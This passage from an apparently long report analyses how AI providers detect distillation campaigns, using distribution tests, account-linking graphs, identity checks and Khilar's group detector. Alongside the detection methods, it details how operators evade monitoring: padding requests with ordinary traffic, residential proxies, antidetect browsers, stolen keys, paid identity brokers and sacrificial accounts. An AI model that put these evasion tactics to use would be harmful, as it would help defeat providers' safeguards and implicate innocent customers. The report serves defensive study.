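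They tried the test on 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones, using windows of 1,500 queries. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods and were medical questions, reading-comprehension questions inside a template, and text derived from Wikipedia. Most of the ordinary queries came from standard language datasets, such as collections of film reviews and news articles. The table gives the share of windows flagged, on average and for two of the pairings.

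| Attack queries in the window | Average of 14 pairings | Templated questions among the same questions without the template | Wikipedia text among yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 100% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 100% | 51.3% |
| 25% or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Detection rates vary widely around these averages, depending on the pairing. The template makes attack queries easy to recognise even at 5%, but the Wikipedia text is so close in meaning to the yes-or-no questions that the test nearly always misses it at that level. Another method, which scores each query separately and averages the scores, did better at 5%, with 70.5% detection, but it also flagged 14.2% of harmless windows.

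Most of these pairings are probably easier to tell apart than the traffic a real provider receives. Encyclopedia text would stand out on a service that only receives film reviews, but a general chatbot receives both every day. Only one pairing used ordinary queries from a real chatbot log, and those were all about medicine.

The test also depends on a clean reference. When the researchers contaminated 1% of the reference with attack queries, detection at the 5% level fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% contamination, the test flagged 62.7% of clean windows but only 0.3% of windows containing 5% attack queries, because those now matched the reference. A provider that has served an undiscovered campaign for months may have a similarly contaminated reference.

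### How mixing weakens the signal

Mixing makes a campaign harder to detect faster than one might expect. Take any measurable feature of a request, such as whether it concerns maths, and let its average be μ_b in ordinary traffic and μ_c in the campaign. If the campaign supplies a share *r* of a window, the average for the whole window is

(1 − r) μ_b + r μ_c = μ_b + r (μ_c − μ_b)

The shift away from ordinary traffic therefore shrinks in proportion to *r*. Chance also moves the average, typically by σ/√n in a window of *n* independent requests, where σ is the feature's standard deviation. For the shift to exceed this by a chosen factor *z*, the window must contain at least

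n = z² σ² / (r² (μ_c − μ_b)²)

requests. This number grows as 1/r². A window with 10% campaign traffic needs about 100 times as many requests as one with nothing else, and a window with 1% needs about 10,000 times as many.

MMD follows the same 1/r² rule. In the maths example, halving the excess from ten percentage points to five cuts MMD² to a quarter, from 0.02 to 0.005, while the random error in the score falls only in proportion to 1/n. The experiments fit this pattern. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the window from 100 queries to 1,500 on five of the pairings, detection rose from 4.8% to 93.6% at 10% mixing and from 1.2% to 74.4% at 5% mixing. By the 1/r² rule, the test would need a window of 6,000 queries to do as well at 5% mixing as it did at 10% with 1,500.

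The formula also includes how much the campaign differs from ordinary traffic, so a distiller can make detection harder by choosing requests that look more normal. In one experiment, attackers who did this reduced detection from 84% to 70% when their queries made up 5% of the window, but the accuracy of the model they trained fell from 76.4% to 67.4% on a task where guessing would score about 50%. Detection stayed at 100% once their queries made up 10% of the window.

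Khilar derives a related limit on how much a distiller can hide. If the smallest detectable share falls as 1/√n, the number of campaign requests that can go unnoticed grows only as √n. In the chat log, 1.48% of requests were useful for a maths campaign. A distiller sending 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks could hide about 51 useful requests beyond the roughly 291 expected in the same volume of ordinary traffic. This very small number assumes that the provider already knows which accounts to watch.

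Collecting more requests reduces only random variation. If the share of maths questions rises by one percentage point before exams, the rise is just as large in a window of a billion requests as in a window of a thousand. A campaign that moves the average by less than such ordinary changes stays hidden however large the window is. Liu and colleagues could not have seen this problem in their experiments, because they drew their harmless test windows at random from the same datasets as the reference.

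On Khilar's weekly chat data, the MMD test caught a maths campaign in 60% of weeks, even though campaign accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each window. It also raised a false alarm in 11.6% of harmless weeks, although Khilar had set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. A campaign with a broad mixture of instructions hardly changes the balance of subjects, and the test caught such a campaign in 1% of weeks.

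### Estimating the scripted share of a mixture

An MMD alarm indicates that a window is unusual but gives no direct estimate of how much of it is suspicious. Herley (2026), in *Estimating the Amount of Script-generated Traffic in a Mixture*, shows how to calculate a minimum without any labelled examples of good or bad traffic. He treats the observed traffic as a mixture:

Observed = α · Clean + (1 − α) · Bot

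The method gives an upper bound on α, the clean share of traffic, and therefore a lower bound on the bot share. It requires two features that are independent in clean traffic. Region and time would qualify if each region's share of real users stayed the same from week to week.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests over two weeks. Region A sends 400 each week, while region B sends 50 in the first week and 150 in the second. In clean traffic, the ratio between the regions must be the same in both weeks, and the clean requests from a region in a given week cannot outnumber the requests observed. The most clean traffic that meets both conditions is 400 requests from A and 50 from B each week, or 900 in total. At least 100 of the 1,000 requests, or 10%, must therefore be scripted. The true share could be higher, since scripts that copy the real users' pattern would be counted as clean.

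A table with constant proportions is a rank-one matrix, and Herley gives an efficient method for finding the best one when there are many rows and columns. Real counts never have exactly constant proportions, so he also derives confidence intervals. He tested the method on followers of Twitter accounts. It estimated that bots made up over 90% of the followers of accounts for sale on an open marketplace, and under 20% of the followers of academic conferences and well-known researchers.

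A model provider couldn't use the result in quite the same way, because almost all API requests come from programs, including those from honest customers. A high scripted share would therefore be no evidence of distillation. The provider could still use the calculation to estimate how much of its traffic departs from a stable pattern, but a popular app launching in region B in the second week would produce exactly the same table. The provider therefore needs two features that stay independent of each other through ordinary changes in its business but lose that independence during a distillation campaign. Nobody has yet published such a pair for language-model traffic.

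The bound also does not identify which requests are scripted. *Automated Detection of Automated Traffic* (Herley, 2022) describes an earlier method that looks for clusters of automated behaviour instead. On Twitter data, it performed about as well as Botometer, an established bot-detection tool.

### False alarms per request, account and window

A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per request, account or batch. If a detector flags 0.1% of harmless accounts, most of its flags will again be wrong because campaign accounts are rare. A hypothetical provider with 10 million accounts, 5,000 of them in a campaign, would get 4,500 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones if its detector caught 90% of the campaign accounts. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the provider would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.005%, or one harmless account in 20,000,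 without losing any detections.

If the detector judges requests instead, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives about 10 wrong flags for a customer who sends 10,000 harmless requests. If the errors are independent, that customer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting no flags, while someone who sends 100 requests has a 90% chance. A provider that suspended accounts at the first flag would soon suspend nearly all of its largest customers. It could compare the number of flags with each customer's volume, but it would then be judging accounts, so it would have to measure the false-alarm rate again for them.

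Liu and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per window of requests. A provider with 15 million requests a day could divide them into 10,000 windows of 1,500, which would produce about 30 false alarms a day at that rate. Ten windows of 1.5 million requests would produce far fewer, but each alarm would cover thousands of accounts, most of them probably harmless.

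## Linking accounts through registration, payment, network and device records

An alarm covering thousands of accounts is of little use until the provider can tell which accounts belong together. Account records can help because people who open accounts in bulk tend to reuse things like payment cards, servers and patterns for making up email addresses.

A provider can organise these traces as a graph. Each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts that share a card, an IP address, a device, a sign-up pattern or a distinctive detail in their request metadata. In practice it is easier to make the card or the address a node as well, and to connect each account to it. A card used by 1,000 accounts then needs 1,000 edges, whereas joining every pair of accounts would take 499,500. Each edge also needs a date, since an IP address that belongs to one household in March may belong to another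 in April.

The simplest way to find a group is to start at one account and follow the edges until no new accounts turn up, but the provider has to weigh the edges first. If every edge counts the same, the group soon fills with unrelated customers. Suppose a campaign account and a student's account have both connected through a university network. That edge would add the student's account to the campaign's group, then the accounts of everyone else on campus, then those of everyone who shares a home connection with any of them.

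### Weighing a link

A link is good evidence if it is much more common between accounts with the same operator than between unrelated accounts. The likelihood ratio (LR) measures this:

LR = P(link | same operator) / P(link | unrelated accounts)

If several links are independent, the provider can multiply their ratios:

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, 50 of them in a campaign, and its analysts have confirmed one of the 50. Of the other accounts, 49 belong to the campaign and 99,950 don't, so the odds that a randomly picked account belongs to it are about 1 to 2,040. The confirmed account uses a certain university's network, runs on a certain laptop model and signed up in a certain week. If each trait also appears in half of the other campaign accounts and in 1% of the unrelated ones, its likelihood ratio is 50.

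| Traits shared with the confirmed account | Expected campaign accounts | Expected unrelated accounts | Chance that a matching account is in the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 24.5 | 999.5 | 2% |
| Network and laptop | 12.3 | 10.0 | 55% |
| Network, laptop and sign-up week | 6.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

A shared network alone is very weak evidence that accounts are linked, while a match on all three traits is close to conclusive. But requiring all three finds only about 6 of the 49 accounts. A provider can look for the rest by treating those six as confirmed and repeating the search, though one wrongly included account could lead it to add innocent accounts that share traits with it.

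One rare link can provide as much evidence as several common ones. If a tenth of the campaign's accounts use the confirmed account's payment card, and only one unrelated account in 100,000 does, a match is 10,000 times as likely for a campaign account as for an unrelated one. An account that matches on the card alone then has an 83% chance of belonging to the campaign.

### When the links are not independent

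Multiplying the ratios is valid only if unrelated customers acquire the traits independently, but students tend to acquire them together. Suppose the university lends out laptops and recommends the AI service to new students in the first week of term, so that 300 of its 1,000 accounts have all three traits, instead of the 0.1 unrelated matches expected from the multiplication. A matching account then has a 2% chance of belonging to the campaign, no better than with the network alone, while an analyst using the formula would put the chance at 98%.

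Several matching traces can have a single cause. In its September report, Anthropic describes a bird flu researcher who reached Claude from an unsupported region through a rented American server, using an automatically generated username at a privacy-focused email provider. The reseller's account behind the orthopoxvirus grant application similarly used a random email address and anonymising American infrastructure. Anyone who wants to hide their location might leave these traces, so even together they are weak evidence of a shared operator. Anthropic had a rarer link for the reseller, whose operator had logged in through proxies that a banned account farm also used.

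Many of the details in a device record depend on one another. A device fingerprint combines details such as screen size, fonts and graphics hardware, which a website can read from a visitor's browser. In *Large-Scale Measurement and Real-World Mitigation of Web Browser Fingerprinting in the Wild*, Ritter, Kilic and colleagues used data from almost 25 million Firefox users and found that a few of these details and their combinations largely determine how identifiable a browser is, while adding up many independent measurements matters less. A provider that treated twenty matching details as twenty independent signs that two accounts are linked would greatly overrate the match. It is safer to measure how often the whole combination occurs among ordinary customers.

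### What Anthropic says it linked

Anthropic's February disclosure briefly describes the evidence for each of the three campaigns it reports. Anthropic found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek, which it took as a sign that software was balancing the load between them. This evidence links the accounts to each other but not to DeepSeek. Anthropic made that connection using request metadata, which it says it traced to specific researchers at the company.

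Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types over several access routes, which Anthropic says made them harder to recognise as one operation. Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff was therefore especially valuable, because a link to a person can connect accounts that have little else in common. Anthropic hasn't explained what the metadata contained, but requests can include details that identify a person. Coding assistants, for example, can send file paths that include a username.

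Anthropic linked the campaign to MiniMax using request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and the company's product roadmap. Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax released the model being trained, and could therefore follow the work from data collection to launch. A roadmap match helps support such a link but is weak evidence alone, because AI companies release models so often that some launch will follow almost any burst of requests.

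The type of link also affects whom the provider finds. Sign-up details and payment cards may lead to the merchant who opened the accounts, and IP addresses to the proxy operator who bought them. Rival laboratories can share a pool, so accounts with related cards may be a merchant's stock rather than one laboratory's campaign. The operators of the dating apps that reached Claude through Chinese proxies were easier to identify because their API traffic passed through an American proxy server that Anthropic could name, and some employees held accounts directly, alongside the company's throwaway ones.

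### Warning signs in one account's history

In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend volume checks, such as looking for maximum use from the first day. A provider can run these checks on each account without comparing it with others. The checks work on resold accounts because the operator has paid for a fixed allowance, has customers waiting and may lose the account within days, so it has a strong incentive to use the allowance immediately.

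Some individuals also use several accounts and replace those that are banned. Cheng, in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, interviewed Xiaopai Liu, the founder of an AI image generator, who usually needs the allowance of six or seven top-tier Claude subscriptions for his work. He estimates that he has lost nearly 20 accounts to bans, and for a while he bought a new one each time. His accounts might well appear in a provider's records as a linked cluster, each heavily used from its first day. He was breaking Anthropic's regional rules, but he wanted the accounts for programming.

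Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists two more of the advisory's indicators, around-the-clock use and sudden changes in identifying metadata. Constant use would once have been a good sign that several people shared an account, but a single programmer can now leave a coding agent running overnight. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also lists similar registration and payment details across accounts, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

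These signs are most useful as additional traits in the graph. Heavy use from the first day is common, but much less common among forty accounts that also share a rare payment link. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) likewise recommends combining account, payment, network and request data, because legitimate company workloads can produce some of the same signals. The signs are not independent, though. An account with company-scale throughput on a personal plan will nearly always have use out of proportion to its price, so a provider shouldn't count the two as separate evidence.

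### Disguised and misleading records

Anthropic says the first pool of accounts Alibaba used relied on residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Residential proxies pass requests through home internet connections, so the accounts appear to belong to different households, and blocking an IP address may cut off the people who live there. Disposable email services supply a new address for each account. The accounts may still share an email domain, but so do many unrelated people. Virtual cards have different numbers even when the same person pays for all of them. The card issuer can see who is paying, but the AI provider usually can't.

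Operators can disguise devices too. TechRadar's *AI 'antidetect' browsers are making scams, fraud, and influence operations harder to spot* describes browsers that give each account its own fingerprint, which makes accounts on one machine appear to come from separate devices. Marketing agencies also use these browsers to manage accounts, so detecting one doesn't prove fraud.

Dekker (2026), in *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, studied a tool that creates cloud accounts in bulk and concluded that its randomised device fingerprints can help defenders catch it. The details of a real device's fingerprint depend on each other, since a given graphics chip comes with certain operating systems and screens. Software that picks each value separately can produce combinations that no real device has. A thousand new accounts with such fingerprints are suspicious as a group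 even if no two fingerprints are the same.

Dekker also warns that a reported fingerprint is untrusted input, because the customer's own computer supplies it. Some privacy browsers deliberately randomise details, so a provider has to weigh the fingerprint like any other trait. Most fingerprints will come from sign-ups and logins, because programs that use the API don't normally run in a browser.

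Stolen credentials cause a different problem because the name, card and payment history belong to a real customer, and any links to other accounts may lead to that customer's colleagues. Anthropic says proxy services often use stolen API keys, and in an unrelated hacking case in its September report, an attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks. Infostealers, a site that publishes data from the security firm Hudson Rock, describes a trade in stolen session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. A buyer can take over a session whose owner has already passed every identity check. The provider's best chance of detecting the theft is to compare the account with its own past and look for the sudden changes in metadata that the advisory describes. Such changes may only reflect a customer's move to a new office or installation of a new coding tool.

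### Records that another company holds

An intermediary can also keep identifying records from the model's developer. CNAS explains that aggregators can present their own credentials and network address in place of the user's. The aggregators hold the data that would identify the user but have no obligation to share it. Distillers can also run open-source aggregation software themselves, so no outside company has that data. According to SecureWorld's account of the advisory, some campaigns automatically remove identifying metadata before requests leave their own systems.

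Cloud platforms also divide the evidence between companies. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports on a reseller with 881 users that charges 5 to 15% of the official price. The reseller collects Amazon cloud accounts that come with $100 in bonus credits and sends each customer's request through one of them. Okta (2026), the identity security company that investigated the service, thinks fraudulent registrations probably made this possible. Amazon, rather than Anthropic, would have the sign-up records for those accounts.

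Even the cloud company may not combine the evidence. CNAS says the company's security, trust and safety, and commercial teams can each hold part of it, and privacy promises may limit how they use it. CNAS adds that contracts can leave unclear whether the cloud company or the developer is responsible for stopping a campaign.

### Identity checks

Providers can ask customers to prove who they are. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* reports that Anthropic has expanded identity verification over the past year and added biometric checks for some users. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. An identity document is harder to replace than an email address, and two accounts that share a document or face are very strongly linked.

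The burden on honest users depends on which accounts the provider checks. In the worked example, checking everyone who shared the campus network would mean demanding documents from about 1,000 unrelated people to reach 24 or 25 campaign accounts. Checking only accounts with two independent links would reach 12 campaign accounts and about 10 unrelated people.

Many users also dislike the record-keeping. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* relays one user's objection that Anthropic's attributions effectively announce that it can easily de-anonymise its customers. The objection has some force, because a provider cannot know in advance which accounts it will need to trace and so keeps such records on honest customers too. Device fingerprints are especially intrusive. Biometric Update's *Et tu, browser?* quotes Google's 2019 objection that users cannot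 clear a fingerprint as they can a cookie. Browser makers have begun to limit what websites can read, and the protections that Ritter and colleagues helped design for Firefox reduced the share of uniquely identifiable users from 75% to 46%. These protections also make device records less reliable for linking accounts.

Identity checks also fail when a real person takes them on someone else's behalf. Cheng found brokers who pay Indonesians to open Claude accounts for strangers. A student named Azwa said each completed job paid about $3, and she kept a little over $1 of that for finding the recruit. Some recruits had to pass a face check. In November 2026, an Indonesian publication counted 28 online offers of help with Claude's checks, and a price-tracking site listed offers starting at 65 yuan, or about $10.

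At that price, verifying a network of 20,000 accounts would cost about $200,000, which a large AI developer could easily afford. Finding enough people may be harder. Azwa estimated that she had recruited about 20, so a network of that size would need a thousand recruiters like her. Operators of account pools do place bulk orders with at least one broker. Cheng found no data on how long such accounts typically last.

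Brokers may also leave links between accounts. One worker opened her account with an email address and a payment card she received in a group chat, and if brokers reuse those cards, the provider can still connect the accounts. One seller warns its customers that Claude may ban an account immediately after it passes the check. A broker who used a new card for every recruit would leave fewer traces. The name, face and document would all be genuine, and the provider might not be able to tell that someone else was using the account until it started sending requests.

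## Finding coordinated accounts from what they ask

If an operator gives every account a real name, its own card and its own internet connection, the provider has almost no records that link the accounts. But the accounts still have to ask for what the distiller wants, so their requests may have something in common even when nothing else does. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar tests how well a provider can find coordinated accounts from their requests alone.

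### A simulated campaign in real chat traffic

Khilar had to simulate the campaign accounts because no provider has published a log that marks them. The simulations use *WildChat* (2024), a collection of over a million exchanges between people and ChatGPT. The volunteers shared their conversations in return for free access and did not need to register. Each volunteer is identified only by a hashed IP address, a code that stands in for the real one, and Khilar treats each code as an account.

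This is a rough substitute, because a whole university can share one address and one person using a VPN can appear under several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, removed 3,099 addresses from a later release of the data because they probably belonged to shared networks. Those addresses had carried 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. In Khilar's test, each of these addresses could look like one very busy customer.

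Khilar developed the detector on 56 weeks of English requests, ending in April 2024, and adjusted it repeatedly after seeing results on the last 24 weeks. Results on data used to adjust a detector tend to be too optimistic, so Khilar then froze the design and ran it once on requests from 17 later weeks.

A traffic window usually covered one week and held 64 to 364 accounts with at least ten requests each. The 50 campaign accounts replaced ordinary ones and sent about 1,640 requests a week, or about 33 each. In the simplest version, all their requests were maths problems from MetaMathQA, a public training set. In the final test, a detection counted only if the detector raised an alarm with the campaign present and raised none on the same window without it.

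### From requests to a suspicious group

The detector starts by turning each request into an embedding, as the MMD test does. It then condenses all of an account's embeddings into one topic fingerprint, using 300 random probes. Each probe is a direction in the space of embeddings, together with a scale. A request's position along the probe sets the angle of an arrow of length one, and the detector adds up the arrows for all the account's requests. If the requests are on one subject, the arrows point roughly the same way and their sum is long. If the requests are scattered, the arrows mostly cancel. For account *a* and probe ω, the sum is

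ρ_a(ω) = Σ_x e^(−i ω·φ(x))

where *x* runs over the account's requests, φ(x) is the embedding of a request, and the exponential is the standard way to write an arrow with a given angle.

The next step compares the fingerprint with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks:

y_a = V^(−1/2) (ρ_a − n_a μ) / √n_a

Here n_a is the number of requests the account sent, μ is the average contribution of an ordinary request, and V measures how much these contributions vary. Subtracting n_a μ removes what an ordinary account of the same size would produce, and dividing by √n_a keeps accounts from standing out just because they send many requests. The factor with V gives less weight to differences that are common among ordinary requests. The result, y_a, measures how far the account departs from recent traffic and in which direction.

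The detector then compares every account with every other. It stacks the adjusted fingerprints as the rows of a matrix Y and computes

C = Y Yᵀ / r

where *r* is the number of values in each fingerprint. The entry for two accounts is large when both depart from ordinary traffic in the same direction, for example towards algebra. To find a group of such accounts, the detector calculates the matrix's top eigenvector. This assigns a weight to each account, and accounts that depart strongly in a shared direction get the largest weights. The smallest set of accounts that holds half the total weight becomes the suspicious group, G.

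Every week produces some such group, so the detector needs a score to decide whether it is unusual:

T(G) = ln S₄(G) − ln S₀.₅(G)

S₄ measures how tightly the group's requests concentrate on a broad topic, and S₀.₅ measures how many are near-copies of each other. Both would be 1 for unrelated requests. A group gets a high score if its requests share a topic but few are near-copies. The provider uses the scores of whole past weeks to set the alarm threshold at a level that only 1% of harmless windows should exceed.

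Khilar chose this score on the theory that training sets avoid duplicates, while harmless groups often paste the same template, but the experiments contradicted this. Including four rephrasings of each problem reduced detection only from 88% to 80% of weeks. The detector also caught GSM8K questions, which people wrote, more often than generated problems. It seems to respond to any group that concentrates on a subject ordinary users rarely ask about. The score proved useful instead because its normal range changes little from week to week.

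### Hollowing

A single person with narrow interests can interfere with this detector. Suppose a chemistry student asks only about chemistry and has a fingerprint of length 6, while three campaign accounts have fingerprints of length 4 that all point towards maths. The strength of a direction in the matrix is the sum of the squared lengths along it (leaving out the division by *r*). Chemistry gets 36 and maths gets 3 × 16 = 48, so the top eigenvector picks out the campaign.

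The distiller now mixes in an equal number of ordinary requests, which halves the length of the campaign fingerprints to 2. The strength of maths falls to 3 × 4 = 12, and the detector selects the chemistry student instead.

Khilar's solution is to remove each account's similarity to itself, which appears on the diagonal of the matrix, and to compare only the directions of the fingerprints. This is called hollowing. After subtracting the average fingerprint of the week from every account, the detector calculates

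R_ab = (y_a · y_b) / (|y_a| |y_b|) for two different accounts, and R_aa = 0

The similarity between two fingerprints is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the example (again ignoring the subtraction of the average), the student has a similarity of 0 to every other account and gets a strength of 0. Each campaign account has a similarity of 1 to the other two, so the maths direction has a strength of 2, even after padding.

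Real padding has some effect, because the added requests also push each fingerprint in its own random direction. But the shared direction remains, and 50 accounts give 1,225 pairs in which it can show up. Khilar calls using this matrix to choose the group "hollowed selection". The score for the chosen group is the same as before.

### The benign-coordination barrier

Hollowing removes individuals with narrow interests but not groups of them. Students in a class working through the same homework have fingerprints that point the same way, as a campaign's accounts do, so any adjustment to the matrix that removes the class could also remove a campaign. Khilar's central idea is that a campaign must therefore stand out more than the week's most distinctive harmless group to be detected.

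The benign-coordination barrier, B_α(A), is the score that the highest-scoring harmless group exceeds in only a share α of weeks with *A* accounts. The detector catches a campaign exactly when the campaign scores above this barrier. With α = 1%, a provider could take the highest score from each of 1,000 harmless weekly windows and set the barrier at about the tenth-highest of those scores.

Khilar admits that this definition nearly restates what a threshold is. It is still useful because the barrier depends only on harmless traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign. The definition also explains why a provider whose customers are more alike could miss a campaign that another provider catches easily.

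One harmless group of accounts can hide a campaign. In a simulation with 100 users of an image classifier, Khilar's detectors caught every campaign when the users behaved independently, but none when each window contained a tight cluster of ten ordinary accounts. Queries in these clusters were 83 to 159 times as concentrated as independent queries, while the campaigns' queries were 26 to 30 times as concentrated.

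Real chat users were much less coordinated than that. Khilar compared the top eigenvalue of the hollowed matrix (the strength of its leading direction) with its value after randomly shuffling the requests among the accounts. The real value was only 1.14 times the shuffled one in the development weeks and 2.22 times in the later weeks. Business customers who send templates from several accounts might well be more alike, but nobody has published this measurement for a provider's API traffic.

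The theory also predicts that the threshold will rise as a provider gains customers, because more groups have a chance to reach a high score. In Khilar's data, the threshold showed no upward trend between 250 and 10,000 accounts. However, Khilar assembled the larger populations from different weeks of the year, which breaks up classes and trends that would have appeared together in a real week.

### Which campaigns the detector caught

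The table shows how often each version of the detector caught a campaign in the 17 untouched weeks. The ranges cover two sentence encoders and two ways of choosing the accounts in a window, where Khilar tested them.

| What the campaign accounts send | Original selection | Hollowed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems from a public dataset | 86–90% | 100% |
| Half maths problems, half real users' requests | 0% | 50–96% |
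| Real users' requests, half of them chosen for maths | 0% | 3–4% |
| Real users' requests chosen at random | 0% | 0% |
| No campaign (share of harmless windows flagged) | 1.0–1.8% | 0.3–1.9% |

Both versions catch a naive campaign in nearly every week, but only hollowed selection catches a padded one. Its detection rate for padded campaigns was 50 to 57% with the main encoder in small windows, 89% with a second encoder, and 96% when the windows included every account with at least five requests that week. Khilar also tried scoring up to 20 groups per window and keeping the highest score. This caught no padded campaigns in the untouched weeks, because harmless windows also get up to 20 chances to produce a high score, so the threshold has to rise.

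The subject of a campaign's prompts affects detection as much as padding does. In the development weeks, the original version caught campaigns of programming tasks 62% of the time, campaigns of real prompts from one narrow subject 12% of the time, and campaigns based on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions on many subjects, only 1% of the time. A laboratory that wants a broad mixture of training data is therefore hard to find by this method, even if it makes no effort to hide.

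The detector also caught the campaign in 94% of weeks when Khilar put the same template in front of every maths problem. The group test could therefore lead analysts to a fixed prompt like the one Anthropic found in Alibaba's requests.

These detection rates come from windows in which at least a tenth of the accounts belonged to the campaign, and the detector does much worse when the share is smaller. It also needs the campaign's accounts to appear in the same window. When Khilar divided a population into small windows with one campaign account in each, every detector failed in all 352 tests.

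### An alarm names only part of a campaign

When the original version raised an alarm in the development weeks, 94 to 100% of the accounts in the flagged group belonged to the campaign. But the group included only 12 to 31% of the campaign's accounts, or about 6 to 16 out of 50. If the provider banned only the flagged accounts, most of the campaign would continue.

A distiller can also influence which accounts get flagged. In one test, Khilar gave the most distinctive 30% of the requests to five sacrificial accounts. The original detector still raised an alarm in 92% of weeks, but it flagged none of the other 45 accounts. Hollowed selection does not depend on how far each fingerprint departs from ordinary traffic, so in the untouched weeks it still flagged 49 to 59% of the other accounts, as many as when the requests were distributed at random.

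### How long detection takes

A campaign that escapes notice in one week may not escape for a whole year. Khilar uses a classic result by the statistician Abraham Wald to estimate how long a provider needs. If the weekly scores are independent and the campaign continues, the best possible test takes on average about

ln(1/α) / D weeks

Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm over the whole period of watching, and ln is the natural logarithm. D measures how different the weekly scores are with and without a campaign. It is the relative entropy of the two distributions:

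D = Σ_s P₁(s) ln(P₁(s) / P₀(s))

P₁(s) is the probability of score *s* in a week with a campaign, and P₀(s) is its probability in a week without one. If the two distributions are identical, D is 0 and the provider can't detect a campaign from the scores, however long it watches. This would happen if the campaign's requests followed exactly the same pattern as those of real users.

Suppose the provider records only whether the detector raised an alarm each week. The detector raises one in 50% of weeks with a campaign and in 2% of weeks without. Then D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.02) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.98) = 1.27. With α = 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.6, so the provider needs about 3.6 weeks. If the distiller hides well enough that the detector catches it in only 10% of weeks, D falls to 0.084 and the time rises to about 55 weeks. By then the distiller may have finished training and released its model.

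The formula requires P₁, which the provider can't know before it has seen the campaign. Khilar therefore uses a running score that needs only data from past harmless weeks. The score starts at 1, and each week the provider multiplies it by a number that averages no more than 1 if there is no campaign. Without a campaign, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. With the history Khilar had, one week could multiply the score by at most about 9.4, so even the most obvious campaign would take three weeks to push it to 100.

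A provider that doesn't want to wait can act on the first weekly alarm, but false alarms accumulate. In the untouched data, a quarter of the harmless runs produced at least one false alarm within 16 weeks.

### How many useful requests a campaign can hide

The same reasoning gives a limit on how much a distiller can collect without being noticed. Suppose a share *p* of ordinary requests is useful to the distiller. To stay as close as possible to ordinary traffic while raising this share to *c*, the distiller should send real users' requests and simply include more of the useful ones. For each request, the difference from ordinary traffic is then

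d = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))

When *c* is close to *p*, this is approximately (c − p)² / (2p(1 − p)). Over *n* requests, the evidence adds up to n × d, and the distiller is safe from the best possible test as long as the total stays below ln(1/α). If *m* is the number of useful requests beyond the expected *pn*, then c − p = m/n, and solving for *m* gives

m = √(2 p (1 − p) n ln(1/α))

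For a distiller who sends 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks, *n* is 19,680. With *p* = 1.48%, the share of useful maths requests in WildChat, and α = 1%, the formula gives

m = √(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.6) ≈ 51

Together with the 291 useful requests expected anyway, the distiller can collect about 342, which raises their share from 1.48% to 1.74%.

Real detectors are far from this limit, almost entirely because they don't know in advance which accounts to watch. In one of Khilar's campaigns, half of the requests were real maths questions. By the formula, each request differs from ordinary traffic by *d* = 1.42, so an ideal test that knew the accounts would need only three or four requests to detect the campaign. Hollowed selection missed it in at least 96% of weeks, with 1,640 requests in each.

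For a provider that doesn't know the accounts, Khilar derives a separate limit. Suppose a share *q* of harmless accounts mostly ask about the useful subject, and each campaign account imitates one of them. The provider can then only notice that there are too many accounts of this type. Among *A* accounts watched for *w* weeks, the number that can hide is about

K = √(2 A q ln(1/α) / (w (1 − q)))

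With 100,000 accounts, twelve weeks and *q* = 0.25%, the value in WildChat, this comes to about 14 campaign accounts among roughly 250 real users of the same type. This value of *q* is low because few people in WildChat ask mainly about maths. A provider with many programmers among its customers would have a much higher *q* for coding, which is one of the skills distillers want most.

### What hiding costs the distiller

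Escaping detection is of little use to a distiller if the student model learns nothing. Khilar therefore trained a small student, SmolLM2-360M, on the data each campaign would have collected and tested it on 400 GSM8K problems. Before this training, it solved 3.5% of them. The training answers came from the public datasets or from ChatGPT's recorded replies in WildChat.

The student gained 10.4 percentage points from the plain maths campaign of 3,000 requests and 7.6 from the padded one of the same size. It learned about as much from a padded campaign as from an unpadded one half its size, so the ordinary requests were wasted. It gained only 2.2 points from the campaign built from real users' requests, half of which were about maths.

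The maths that people ask chatbots about might just be the wrong kind for GSM8K. To test this, Khilar had a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rewrite suitable problems in the style of WildChat users, but only 395 of 5,000 rewrites passed a classifier as genuine messages. Khilar then resampled the rewrites to match real messages as closely as possible, which left the equivalent of only 151 distinct problems. A campaign using this sample evaded every detector and gained 4.4 points, 42% of the plain campaign's gain. No other campaign that evaded every detector did better.

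Relying on the 42% figure would be unwise. A gain of 4.4 points is about 18 problems out of 400, and Khilar trained each student only twice. The rewriting model was also tiny by current standards, and a laboratory could use a far better one to produce many convincing requests. A company that forwards its own customers' requests has plenty of genuine ones.

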